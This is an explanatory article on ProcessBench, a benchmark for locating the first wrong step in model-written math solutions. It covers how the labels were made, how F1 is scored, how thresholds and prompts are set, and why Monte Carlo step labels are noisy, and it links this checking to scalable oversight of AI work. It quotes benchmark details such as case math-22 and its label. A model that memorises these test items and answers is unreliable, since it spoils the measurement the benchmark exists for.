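# ProcessBench: the Qwen team's benchmark for finding errors in math reasoning steps

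## The task and how the 3,400 test cases were made

ProcessBench is a benchmark that measures how well AI models find mistakes in step-by-step solutions to math problems. It contains 3,400 solutions, all written by language models. Human experts read each solution and marked the first wrong step, or recorded that every step is right. A model being tested has to reach the same verdict. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba first described the benchmark in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) in December 2024, and published the paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025.

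Most tests of mathematics in language models check only the final answer, because a program can easily compare it with an answer key. But wrong reasoning can still lead to a right answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for nearly every other fraction. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often language models reach right answers through wrong reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. They reported that in the best earlier result, 14.0% of the problems the model answered correctly had at least one wrong step in the solution. They kept this figure separate from the ordinary error rate for safety reasons, because wrong answers are easy to filter out automatically, while bad arguments for right answers are much harder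 to catch.

Zheng and colleagues connect the checking of steps to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. When a system approaches or exceeds human ability, people may have no answer key and lack the time or skill to read every solution. Zheng and colleagues hope that language models can do some of this checking. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had already noted that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. It also argued that feedback on steps has an advantage for alignment, because it directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse.

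Two kinds of model can do this checking. The first is a process reward model (PRM), which developers train to score each step of a solution, here for correctness. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, about 800,000 labels that people gave to steps in solutions to competition problems. After each step, their model outputs one token predicting whether the step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct gives a score for the whole solution. Developers can use such scores to choose among candidate solutions or as a reward in training.

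A critic model is a general language model with no special training for this task. The tester gives it the problem, the numbered steps and a prompt asking for a review, and the model replies with the number of the first wrong step. It can reason at length before answering, whereas an ordinary PRM must judge each step immediately.

### The task

Each test case consists of a problem and a solution in n steps, s₀ to sₙ₋₁. The model under test must output the index of the first step that the experts judged wrong, or −1 if they found no errors. Steps are numbered from 0, so a label of 2 means the third step.

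Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation, a slip in algebra or a misapplied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands a mathematical idea or the problem itself;
- completeness errors, where it leaves out a condition, a constraint or a justification, and the gap affects the validity of the solution.

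The list was a guide, and annotators could go beyond it using their own judgement. They did not record the type of each error because the authors thought classifying errors was intractable.

ProcessBench does not label steps after the earliest error. Suppose a step computes x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value, and experts could disagree about whether those later steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues had also stopped labeling at the first mistake, partly to limit the cost of human labeling. As a result, a ProcessBench label doesn't show whether a solution contains further mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark, requires a verdict on every step.

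### A worked case: math-22

Zheng and colleagues print one example in full, math-22. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the five-step solution.

Step 0 gives the rule that the cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°. Both steps are right, but 208 is outside the permitted range, so the answer must be another angle with the same cosine. Step 2 uses the cosine's symmetry about 180° but writes it as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). This equation has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Step 3 rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, and step 4 gives the answer as 28.

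The label is 2. Step 2 describes the symmetry correctly in words, but its formula should be cos θ = cos(360° − θ). That formula gives 360 − 208 = 152, the right answer. The cosines of 152° and 208° are both about −0.88, while the cosine of 28° is about +0.88.

Step 3 also shows why the labels mark only the first error. The cosine of −28° equals the cosine of 28°, so the step is correct on its own, but it is useless in a solution that should never have reached −28°. A model that answers 3 or 4 on this case gets no credit, even if it detects that the solution went wrong.

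### From public problems to labelled solutions

Earlier datasets offered little material for this kind of test. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test set, all from one model. MathCheck-GSM has 516 cases, but its problems are at grade school level and its errors come from synthetic editing. The Qwen team wanted harder problems and mistakes that models had made on their own.

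ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of four public collections: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. MATH consists of competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH reach the level of mathematical olympiads. Every problem has a final answer that a program can compare with a key, so ProcessBench excludes problems that ask only for a proof.

Twelve open models wrote the solutions, eight from Alibaba's own Qwen series and four from Meta's Llama series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The team left out the four weakest performers for the two olympiad sets, and a bug in the code kept two of the largest models out of the MATH subset. Based on the published counts for each model, Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions, a little over two thirds.

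The team next standardized how solutions were divided into steps. Models usually separate steps with a blank line, but some do so after nearly every sentence and others run a whole argument together. If the experts had worked on the raw text, "the first wrong step" would have meant a line in one solution and half a page in another. The team therefore removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones where a logically complete step ended. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

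Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also written some of the solutions, then compared each final answer with the reference answer. The team selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, taking 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from each of the other three sets. They also balanced the selection so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models supplied too many solutions.

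The annotators were experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics who first completed a tutorial and a mandatory exam. Even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over olympiad solutions when they were unsure how to solve the problem, although they only had to find a mistake in an existing solution. The team therefore showed annotators the reference solution and answer for each problem, but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

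Three experts first labeled each solution. If they did not all agree, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three gave the same label. The team removed a solution if no three of the five agreed. It also removed the few solutions, under 1%, whose final answer was marked wrong although the experts had found every step correct, because either the experts had missed an error or the reference answer was wrong. In all, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

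| Subset | Cases with an error | Cases without an error | First three experts unanimous (error / no error) | Right final answers with a process error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% / 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% / 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% / 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% / 80.1% | 51.8% |

The solutions are short by current standards, averaging between five and nine steps depending on the subset. Many of the errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 for the olympiad sets.

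### Wrong steps behind right answers

The team balanced the sample by final answer, but the experts' labels were not balanced. In Omni-MATH, 500 of the 1,000 solutions end in the right answer, but only 241 have no wrong step. The other 259 reach the right answer with a process error, meaning a wrong step in the solution regardless of its final answer. That is 51.8% of the solutions with right answers, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K. This rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. Zheng and colleagues believe they were the first to show this pattern. The uneven split between cases with and without an error is also a reason to score accuracy on the two groups separately, as the benchmark's F1 score does.

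These rates come from a sample for which the team chose the mix of models and discarded disputed cases, so 51.8% is not the rate for any particular model on Omni-MATH. Discarding those cases may well have lowered the figure, because experts agree less readily on where an error is than that there is no error. The rates rise too steeply from one subset to the next for sampling to be a likely explanation.

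In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that earn a reward, which is commonly given whenever the final answer matches the key. On solutions like those in the Omni-MATH subset, more than half of these rewards would go to flawed arguments, and the Qwen team sees this as an underlying limitation of the method. The inference is plausible, but the ProcessBench study examined finished solutions and did not train models with such rewards. Uesato and colleagues had already trained models this way on GSM8K, with mixed results. When their model started from a few examples in its prompt and learned from final answers alone, at least 12.4% of its correct answers came from faulty solutions. When the model first studied solutions written by people, and a reward model chose among its attempts, the figure after training on final answers was 3.7%, about the same as for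 their methods with step-level feedback. All these estimates have wide margins. Some later work has moved in the direction the Qwen team favoured. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model for mathematical proofs that learns from a trained verifier of the argument, as a way to move beyond rewards for final answers.

It is harder to say how far the rates apply to newer models, because the generators all date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, the type that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. *OPV* (2025), which introduces a verifier for such long chains, claims that models without this ability typically make more elementary errors, while newer models make subtler ones.

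The closest comparison from 2026 is in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Eight of these errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect what the question asked. Only the other two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violinist fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls.

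The drop from 51.8% to 16% does not measure progress between 2024 and 2026, because the two figures cover different subjects and use different rules for what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first false statement. They count it even if the solution later corrects it, but they do not count an omitted proof or a plausible claim without support. ProcessBench does count a missing justification when the gap affects validity. That difference could be large for olympiad problems, where a model may guess the answer from a few small cases and never prove it. The published labels don't show how many of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions have a gap of this kind and how many contain a false statement, because the annotators did not record types of error. The finding that right answers often conceal wrong steps on hard problems still holds for the models of 2024, but without error types,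 we don't know how serious those steps were or how often the answer depended on them.

### How reliable the labels are

Requiring three matching verdicts from trained mathematicians is a stricter standard than most benchmarks apply. Still, the agreement figures somewhat overstate how often the experts agreed, because they exclude the solutions that the team discarded. The first three experts were unanimous on about two thirds of the 3,400 cases, but that share falls to a little under half if the roughly 30% of solutions that were discarded are included. Based on the published percentages, about 525 of the final labels were decided by three votes to two, and about 200 of these are for Omni-MATH cases with an error.

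Some of this disagreement is inherent in the task, because experts who think a solution is correct all give it the same label, −1, while those who see an error must also agree on its exact location. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The ProcessBench labels are therefore probably more reliable on whether an error exists than on where it begins, and the benchmark requires models to get both right.

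Showing the experts a reference solution made the work feasible, but it may have biased them, because a reader who knows that the final answer is right has less reason to suspect the steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on eight language models acting as checkers. A certified reference answer helped the models greatly with solutions whose final answers were wrong. It showed no sign of helping with solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, where the detection rate fell by about 8 points, a change within the margin of error. No one has tested whether mathematicians react the same way. If they do, ProcessBench has missed some errors in solutions with right answers, and the rates in the table are too low.

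The rule on missing justifications also leaves room for judgement, since two competent readers can disagree on whether a gap affects validity. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) take the step labels in *LeanPRM* from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They note that these labels can differ from ProcessBench's on steps that are true but poorly justified.

Zheng and colleagues concede that some error locations may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems, and that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard ones, which would bias the benchmark towards easier cases. The second problem is probably more important, because a solution on which five experts cannot agree is close to the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle. ProcessBench has to exclude such solutions because scoring requires an agreed human verdict. When only three of the five experts agreed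 on a label, a model that gives a different answer may be right, but the benchmark will still mark it wrong.

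## Running the test and computing the score

PRMs and critic models arrive at their answer to a ProcessBench case in different ways.

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, usually at the line break that ends the step. The tester sets a threshold and counts a step as right if it scores above it. The prediction is the first step that scores below the threshold, or −1 if none does. Many PRMs are classifiers that label each step right or wrong directly, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold.

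Suppose a PRM scored steps 0 to 4 of math-22, the cosine problem whose label is 2, at 0.97, 0.94, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.08 (invented numbers). With a threshold of 0.5, the first step to fail is step 2, so the prediction is correct. With a threshold of 0.3 the prediction becomes 3, and with 0.05 it becomes −1. Both count as wrong, even though 3 marks the solution as faulty.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt for critic models that puts each step inside a numbered tag, asks for a review "paragraph by paragraph" and tells the model to put its answer in a box at the end. On math-22, the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview approved the first two steps and then tested the formula in step 2 on an angle of 30°. The formula fails because the cosines of 30° and 150° have opposite signs, so the model answered 2. The scoring uses only the boxed index, so a critic that names the right step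 for a wrong reason still gets full credit.

Requiring the exact step makes the test much harder. *Hard2Verify* had models judge every step in its own set of solutions. Based on those verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 for judging whether a solution contained any error, but only 62.8 for finding the first one.

### The F1 score

For each subset, Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies. The first, a, is the percentage of solutions with an error for which the model names the labeled step. The second, b, is the percentage of solutions without an error for which it answers −1. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

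F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and never exceeds twice that number. A model that always answers −1, meaning no error, is right on every correct solution (b = 100) and wrong on every flawed one (a = 0), so it scores 0, although it would be right on 48% of the GSM8K cases. A model that reports an error in every solution also scores 0, because b is 0.

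Two published results show how the formula works. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM from 2024, was right on 17.9% of the faulty solutions and 31.9% of the correct ones. Its F1 is 2 × 17.9 × 31.9 / 49.8 = 22.9, slightly below the plain mean of 24.9. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model prompted as a critic, was right on 15.5% of the faulty solutions and 100% of the correct ones. The plain mean would be 57.8, but the F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5 = 26.8. The F1 scores are similar even though the Skywork model rejected about two thirds of the correct solutions, while the Qwen model accepted every correct solution and missed most of the errors. Someone choosing a checker would want to know which kind of failure to expect, and that can't be determined from F1 alone.

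ProcessBench's F1 score combines a and b, whereas the F1 score common in machine learning combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that a model finds, and a is stricter because the model must also find the right step. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that do contain an error, and ProcessBench replaces it with b because precision depends on how common errors are. If a model flagged every Omni-MATH solution, its precision would be 76%, because 759 of the 1,000 solutions contain an error, but its b would be 0. *Hard2Verify* uses the same formula as ProcessBench but calls the score Balanced F1 to avoid confusion.

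Chance level is below 50 here. On nine-step solutions, a model that answers −1 a quarter of the time and otherwise picks a step at random would get a = 8.3 and b = 25, for an F1 of 12.5. This is the best score at that length for any mix of −1 and evenly random steps, although a guesser that favoured early steps could do better, because many errors come early.

The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four subset F1 scores. GSM8K has only 400 cases, while the other subsets have 1,000 each, so each GSM8K case counts 2.5 times as much as a case from the harder subsets. This favours models that do well mainly on easy problems. Weighting the subsets by size would lower Skywork-PRM-7B's average from 42.1 to 37.0 and QwQ-32B-Preview's from 71.5 to 68.5.

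Small differences can also be due to chance because some of the groups are small. Omni-MATH has 241 correct solutions, so the margin of error for b is about six percentage points either way when b is near 50%.

### Settings for PRMs

ProcessBench has no separate development set for choosing a threshold. Zheng and colleagues needed a threshold for only two models, both from Skywork, because the other PRMs they tested output right-or-wrong labels. They picked the threshold with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four subsets. The Skywork models' GSM8K scores are therefore slightly inflated, since the same cases were used to set the threshold and measure the result. On the other subsets, a threshold fitted to easy problems may lower the scores.

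The team also tried the best threshold for each subset. Skywork-PRM-7B's score on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mostly because it accepted 48.1% of the correct solutions instead of 31.9%. Its average over the four subsets rose by less than two points, so the choice of threshold explains little of its poor result.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tuned the threshold on the MATH subset instead of GSM8K, and the best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 depending on the model. They also used MATH to choose a training setting for their own PRM, a temperature that controls how evenly the training signal from a final answer is spread over the steps. They searched 20 values and cited the original threshold procedure as precedent, but choosing among trained versions of a model gives more room to fit the test than choosing a cutoff does. Higher temperatures lowered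 the GSM8K score and raised the scores on the two olympiad sets, so tuning on GSM8K might have produced a different model.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) selects the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset it tests. Zheng and colleagues treated results with a separate best threshold for each subset as an upper bound, so any comparison of such scores with ordinary ones should note the difference. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, takes the cleanest approach by setting thresholds on separate development data for each domain.

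Implicit PRMs involve a further choice. Developers train these models only on whole solutions, for example on whether the final answer is right, and the models have no dedicated output for scoring steps. Testers instead compare the probability that the trained model gives each token with the probability from a reference model, usually a copy from before this training:

score = σ(β × sum of log(p_trained / p_reference))

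Here β is a scaling constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The open question is which tokens to include in the sum. Earlier work added up everything from the start of the solution to the end of the current step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, counted only the tokens of the current step. They compared the two rules on three reward models built on a small Qwen model, Qwen3-0.6B:

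| Reward model | Average F1, whole solution so far | Average F1, current step only |
|---|---|---|
| IPVRM (their own) | 32.1 | 39.1 |
| DPO-RM | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |

All three averages rose, and the two older models swapped places. A plausible reason is that a running total can stay high after a bad step if the earlier steps were good. Gao and colleagues used the new rule in their main results, partly because it gave higher scores. Their own model scored highest under both rules. However, its score of 39.1 under the new rule can't be compared with an implicit PRM's score from an earlier paper that used the running total.

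In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tried three ways of measuring how the score changed over a step, using several models trained without step labels. For each model, he chose the measure and threshold by F1 on GSM8K. His model averaged 44.9, against 43.2 for the best implicit PRM. He tuned the main competitors in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the 1.7-point lead is about as large as the gain Skywork-PRM-7B got from better thresholds alone.

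### Settings for critic models

Critic models need no threshold, but their answers depend on the decoding method. In greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable next token at each step, so the tester gets one answer. In majority voting, the tester samples several answers and takes the most frequent index. Zheng and colleagues used eight samples for the main results of open models and reported greedy results separately. The greedy averages below are means of the subset scores they published.

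| Model | Greedy decoding | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.8 | 32.6 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 36.7 | 29.1 |

Voting raises QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 22 points, moving it from well behind Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to well ahead. Greedy decoding may partly explain the gap, because long chains of reasoning can get stuck in repetition and never reach a boxed answer. That would fit the OlympiadBench results, where greedy decoding lowered the model's accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions by more than 20 points.

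Voting can also lower F1. With greedy decoding, Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on OlympiadBench was 20.9% for faulty solutions and 41.6% for correct ones. With voting, it was 12.0% and 92.0%, and F1 fell from 27.8 to 21.2. This is probably because votes for an error split among several steps, while all votes that the solution is correct go to −1. If three of eight samples answer −1 and the other five name five different steps, −1 wins even though most samples reported an error.

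The published comparison with closed models doesn't use the same method for every model. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered once with greedy decoding and averaged 61.9, while o1-mini answered once with sampling because its interface didn't allow other settings. QwQ-32B-Preview was reported to be competitive with GPT-4o, but its score came from a vote over eight answers. When both models use greedy decoding, GPT-4o leads by almost 13 points, though that may be an unfair test of a reasoning model like QwQ.

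Newer models also have a setting for how much they reason. *Hard2Verify* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at low reasoning effort and 74.6 at high effort when judging every step. Voting over up to 16 low-effort samples from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference to its score.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much. The original prompt asks for the index of the first wrong step, but a tester can ask for a verdict on every step and take the first one marked wrong. *Hard2Verify* compared the two prompts on 23 models, using its own 200 solutions rather than those in ProcessBench. Asking for verdicts raised the F1 for locating the first error for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The gap between Seed-OSS-36B and gpt-oss-20B grew from almost zero to 24 points when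 the prompt asked for verdicts.

The plain mean of the two accuracies for Seed-OSS-36B hardly changed, going from 59.2 to 58.9. Together with the F1 scores, these means imply that one accuracy rose from about 88% to 98% while the other fell from about 30% to 20%. The accuracy that fell is almost certainly the one for faulty solutions, since weaker models in this benchmark tend to approve nearly everything. Asking for a verdict on each step seems to have made this model more lenient.

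The authors suspect that verdicts make a model inspect each step more closely, which helps models that are good at checking steps and can hurt those that aren't. They advise choosing the prompt separately for each model. This makes sense for finding the best checker, but in a benchmark it adds another setting that testers can tune on the test cases. With only 200 solutions, changes of a few points may be noise, and larger ones may not carry over unchanged to ProcessBench.

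### What a reported score should state

Two ProcessBench averages are comparable only if the reader can check how the testers produced them. A report should give:

- both accuracies for each subset, along with the F1 scores and the way they were averaged;
- for a PRM, the rule for scoring a step, the threshold, and the data used to choose them;
- for a critic model, the full prompt, the decoding settings, the number of samples and the reasoning effort;
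- any training setting chosen by its ProcessBench score;
- whether the training data included problems from the benchmark, which the Qwen team removed before training its own PRM on PRM800K.

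## Why most open process reward models did badly

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, they tested five open PRMs, one PRM of their own and 19 critic models. The best open PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, had an average F1 score of 42.1, far below the top critic models. It also scored below the team's own PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model simply fine-tuned on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives F1 scores for most of the open PRMs and the strongest critics of the time.

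| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | open PRM | 38.8 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | open PRM | 50.4 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | open PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | open PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | the team's PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | critic | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
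| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every model did worse on the harder problems, but the open PRMs in the table lost at least half of their GSM8K score on Omni-MATH, while no other model lost much more than a third. Skywork's PRM and the team's own PRM are useful to compare because both start from Qwen2.5-Math models. Skywork's scored slightly higher on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH it accepted only 41.9% of the correct solutions and located 14.0% of the errors, compared with 86.3% and 29.8% for the team's PRM. Retuning Skywork's threshold barely changed its average and added only two points on Omni-MATH.

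### PRMs and critics of the same size

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that existing PRMs typically do worse than the top critic models, but the top open critics have 32 or 72 billion parameters and the open PRMs have 8 billion at most. Among the six open critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the highest average score, 32.6, and the other five score between 5.1 and 19.9. Skywork-PRM-7B beats all six on average, and so does Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, with 36.4. The other three open PRMs score slightly below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and well above the other five critics.

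The averages hide a difference between easier and harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B leads Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 34 points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH, but trails it on OlympiadBench (22.9 to 29.7) and Omni-MATH (21.0 to 27.4). Better thresholds would narrow these two gaps without closing them. This small critic beats all five open PRMs on both olympiad subsets, and majority voting doesn't explain its lead, because it scored even higher on both with greedy decoding. So the PRMs are weak on hard problems even when size is taken into account, although the critic that beats them is hardly usable itself, since it rejected about two thirds of the correct olympiad solutions.

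A PRM looks better when compared with the model it was built from. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 19.9 when prompted as a critic. After fine-tuning on PRM800K, it averaged 56.5, higher than 14 of the 19 critics, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A small model can evidently learn a good deal about checking steps from the right labels.

A small critic can also do well if it reasons at length. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 53.4 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7B reasoning model. It checked about one solution every two seconds on four GPUs, whereas a 7B PRM checked 44 per second. Speed is a major reason developers want PRMs.

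### How Monte Carlo labels work

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers have a program produce them. The usual method, which the Math-Shepherd project used for its PRM and the RLHFlow project roughly followed, is Monte Carlo labeling:

1. Take a problem with a known final answer and a solution that a model has written in steps.
2. Cut the solution off after a given step, and have a model finish it from there several times, often eight.
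3. Count how many of these completions reach the known answer.
4. Turn the count into a label. A soft label is the fraction that succeeded. A hard label calls the step right if at least one completion succeeded, and wrong if none did.

No one has to read the steps, but the method uses a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) estimates that generating eight completions for each of nearly a million steps takes about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains how a binary search can reduce the work. The program tests a step in the middle of a wrong solution, then looks for the first error in the later half if any completion succeeded and in the earlier half if none did.

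The trouble is that a completion can succeed after a wrong step. Take an invented problem: how far does a train travel in 2 hours 30 minutes at 60 km/h? The answer is 150 km. A model writes this solution:

- Step 0: 2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours.
- Step 1: 60 × 2.3 = 138.
- Step 2: The train travels 138 km.

An expert would label this solution 0, because the first error is in step 0. Suppose that seven of the eight completions from step 0 keep the 2.3 hours and get 138, while the eighth corrects it to 2.5 and gets 150. One correct completion is enough for step 0 to get the hard label "right". If all eight completions from step 1 then end at 138, step 1 is labeled as the first wrong step. A PRM trained on this example learns to accept the wrong conversion and reject the correct multiplication.

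The method can also label a correct step as wrong. If an olympiad problem is too hard for the model that writes the completions, all eight may fail even when the first step is correct. A PRM trained on such examples could learn to reject correct work on hard problems. That would fit the results of RLHFlow's two PRMs, which accepted at least 98% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 43% to 52% of the correct olympiad ones.

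Zheng and colleagues name two weaknesses of these labels. The labels depend heavily on the model that produced them, so they may not suit solutions by other models. A right final answer is also poor evidence that the earlier steps were sound, because solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps, especially on hard problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, add that the method measures the wrong quantity: the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. That is what a value model estimates to guide a search. A PRM has to judge whether the step itself is correct, which doesn't depend on which model continues the solution.

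### How often the labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues measured the noise by applying Monte Carlo labeling to ProcessBench's solutions, with eight completions per step. The first-error labels disagreed with the experts' labels in 51.8% of cases when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the completions, and in 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the Qwen model, labels that came too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it could recover from the mistake.

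Using a stronger model therefore doesn't simply fix the problem, because it fails less often after correct steps but also recovers from more wrong ones. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found the same on PRM800K's test data, comparing single steps instead of the position of the first error. Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen models matched the human labels for 61% to 67% of steps, and a model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 1.5 billion.

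They also show how such labels affect a PRM. In one solution, a model finding the prime factors of 10101 treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a direct test of the labels' effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on four sets of labeled solutions. Two sets had Monte Carlo labels, one from Math-Shepherd and one of the team's own. The third contained the same 860,000 solutions as the team's Monte Carlo set, but with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging the steps. The fourth was PRM800K.

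They scored each PRM on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8, the older and more common test. In Best-of-8, a model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. The result is the share of picks with the right final answer. Here Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the figures are averages over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
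|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two sets of 860,000 examples give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. Training on the judge's labels raised the average score by 6.4 points, and the gain came from the hard problems. The judge's labels gave 39.4 on OlympiadBench, against 19.4 for the Monte Carlo labels, but did worse on GSM8K, with 60.9 against 74.0.

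Training on human labels worked best with less than a third as many solutions, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems and half of the benchmark's subsets are harder. This comparison is less controlled, because PRM800K also has different problems and its solutions came from a different model. Still, human labels beat the judge's labels by ten points overall and by about as much on the olympiad subsets.

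More Monte Carlo data may not help much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from 28.9 to 40.1 to the larger dataset, but the two sets also differed in which models wrote and completed the solutions. In an earlier trial, they used about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, or at least three million solutions in total. The resulting PRMs averaged 40.2, almost the same as with 860,000.

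### Why Best-of-8 gave the opposite order

Math-Shepherd's labels came last on both tests. Of the other three sets of labels, the team's Monte Carlo labels came first on Best-of-8 and the human labels came last, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. But the Monte Carlo labels led the human labels by only one point, and about two thirds of that came from one set of problems, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 and 37.1. On OlympiadBench, the human labels were slightly ahead. All four PRMs scored below a majority vote over the eight answers, which reached 66.2 without a PRM.

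Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to Best-of-8 scoring only the final answer, which means that better checking of steps can lower a PRM's result. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a PRM that overlooks the error can pick that solution and get full credit, while a PRM that catches it gives the solution a low score and may pick one with a wrong answer instead.

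ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The team measured how often PRMs identified the first wrong step in each. Their published averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the rates below pool all 521 cases.

| PRM | Errors located in the 521 cases |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd labels | 4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 10% |
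| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K labels | 33% |

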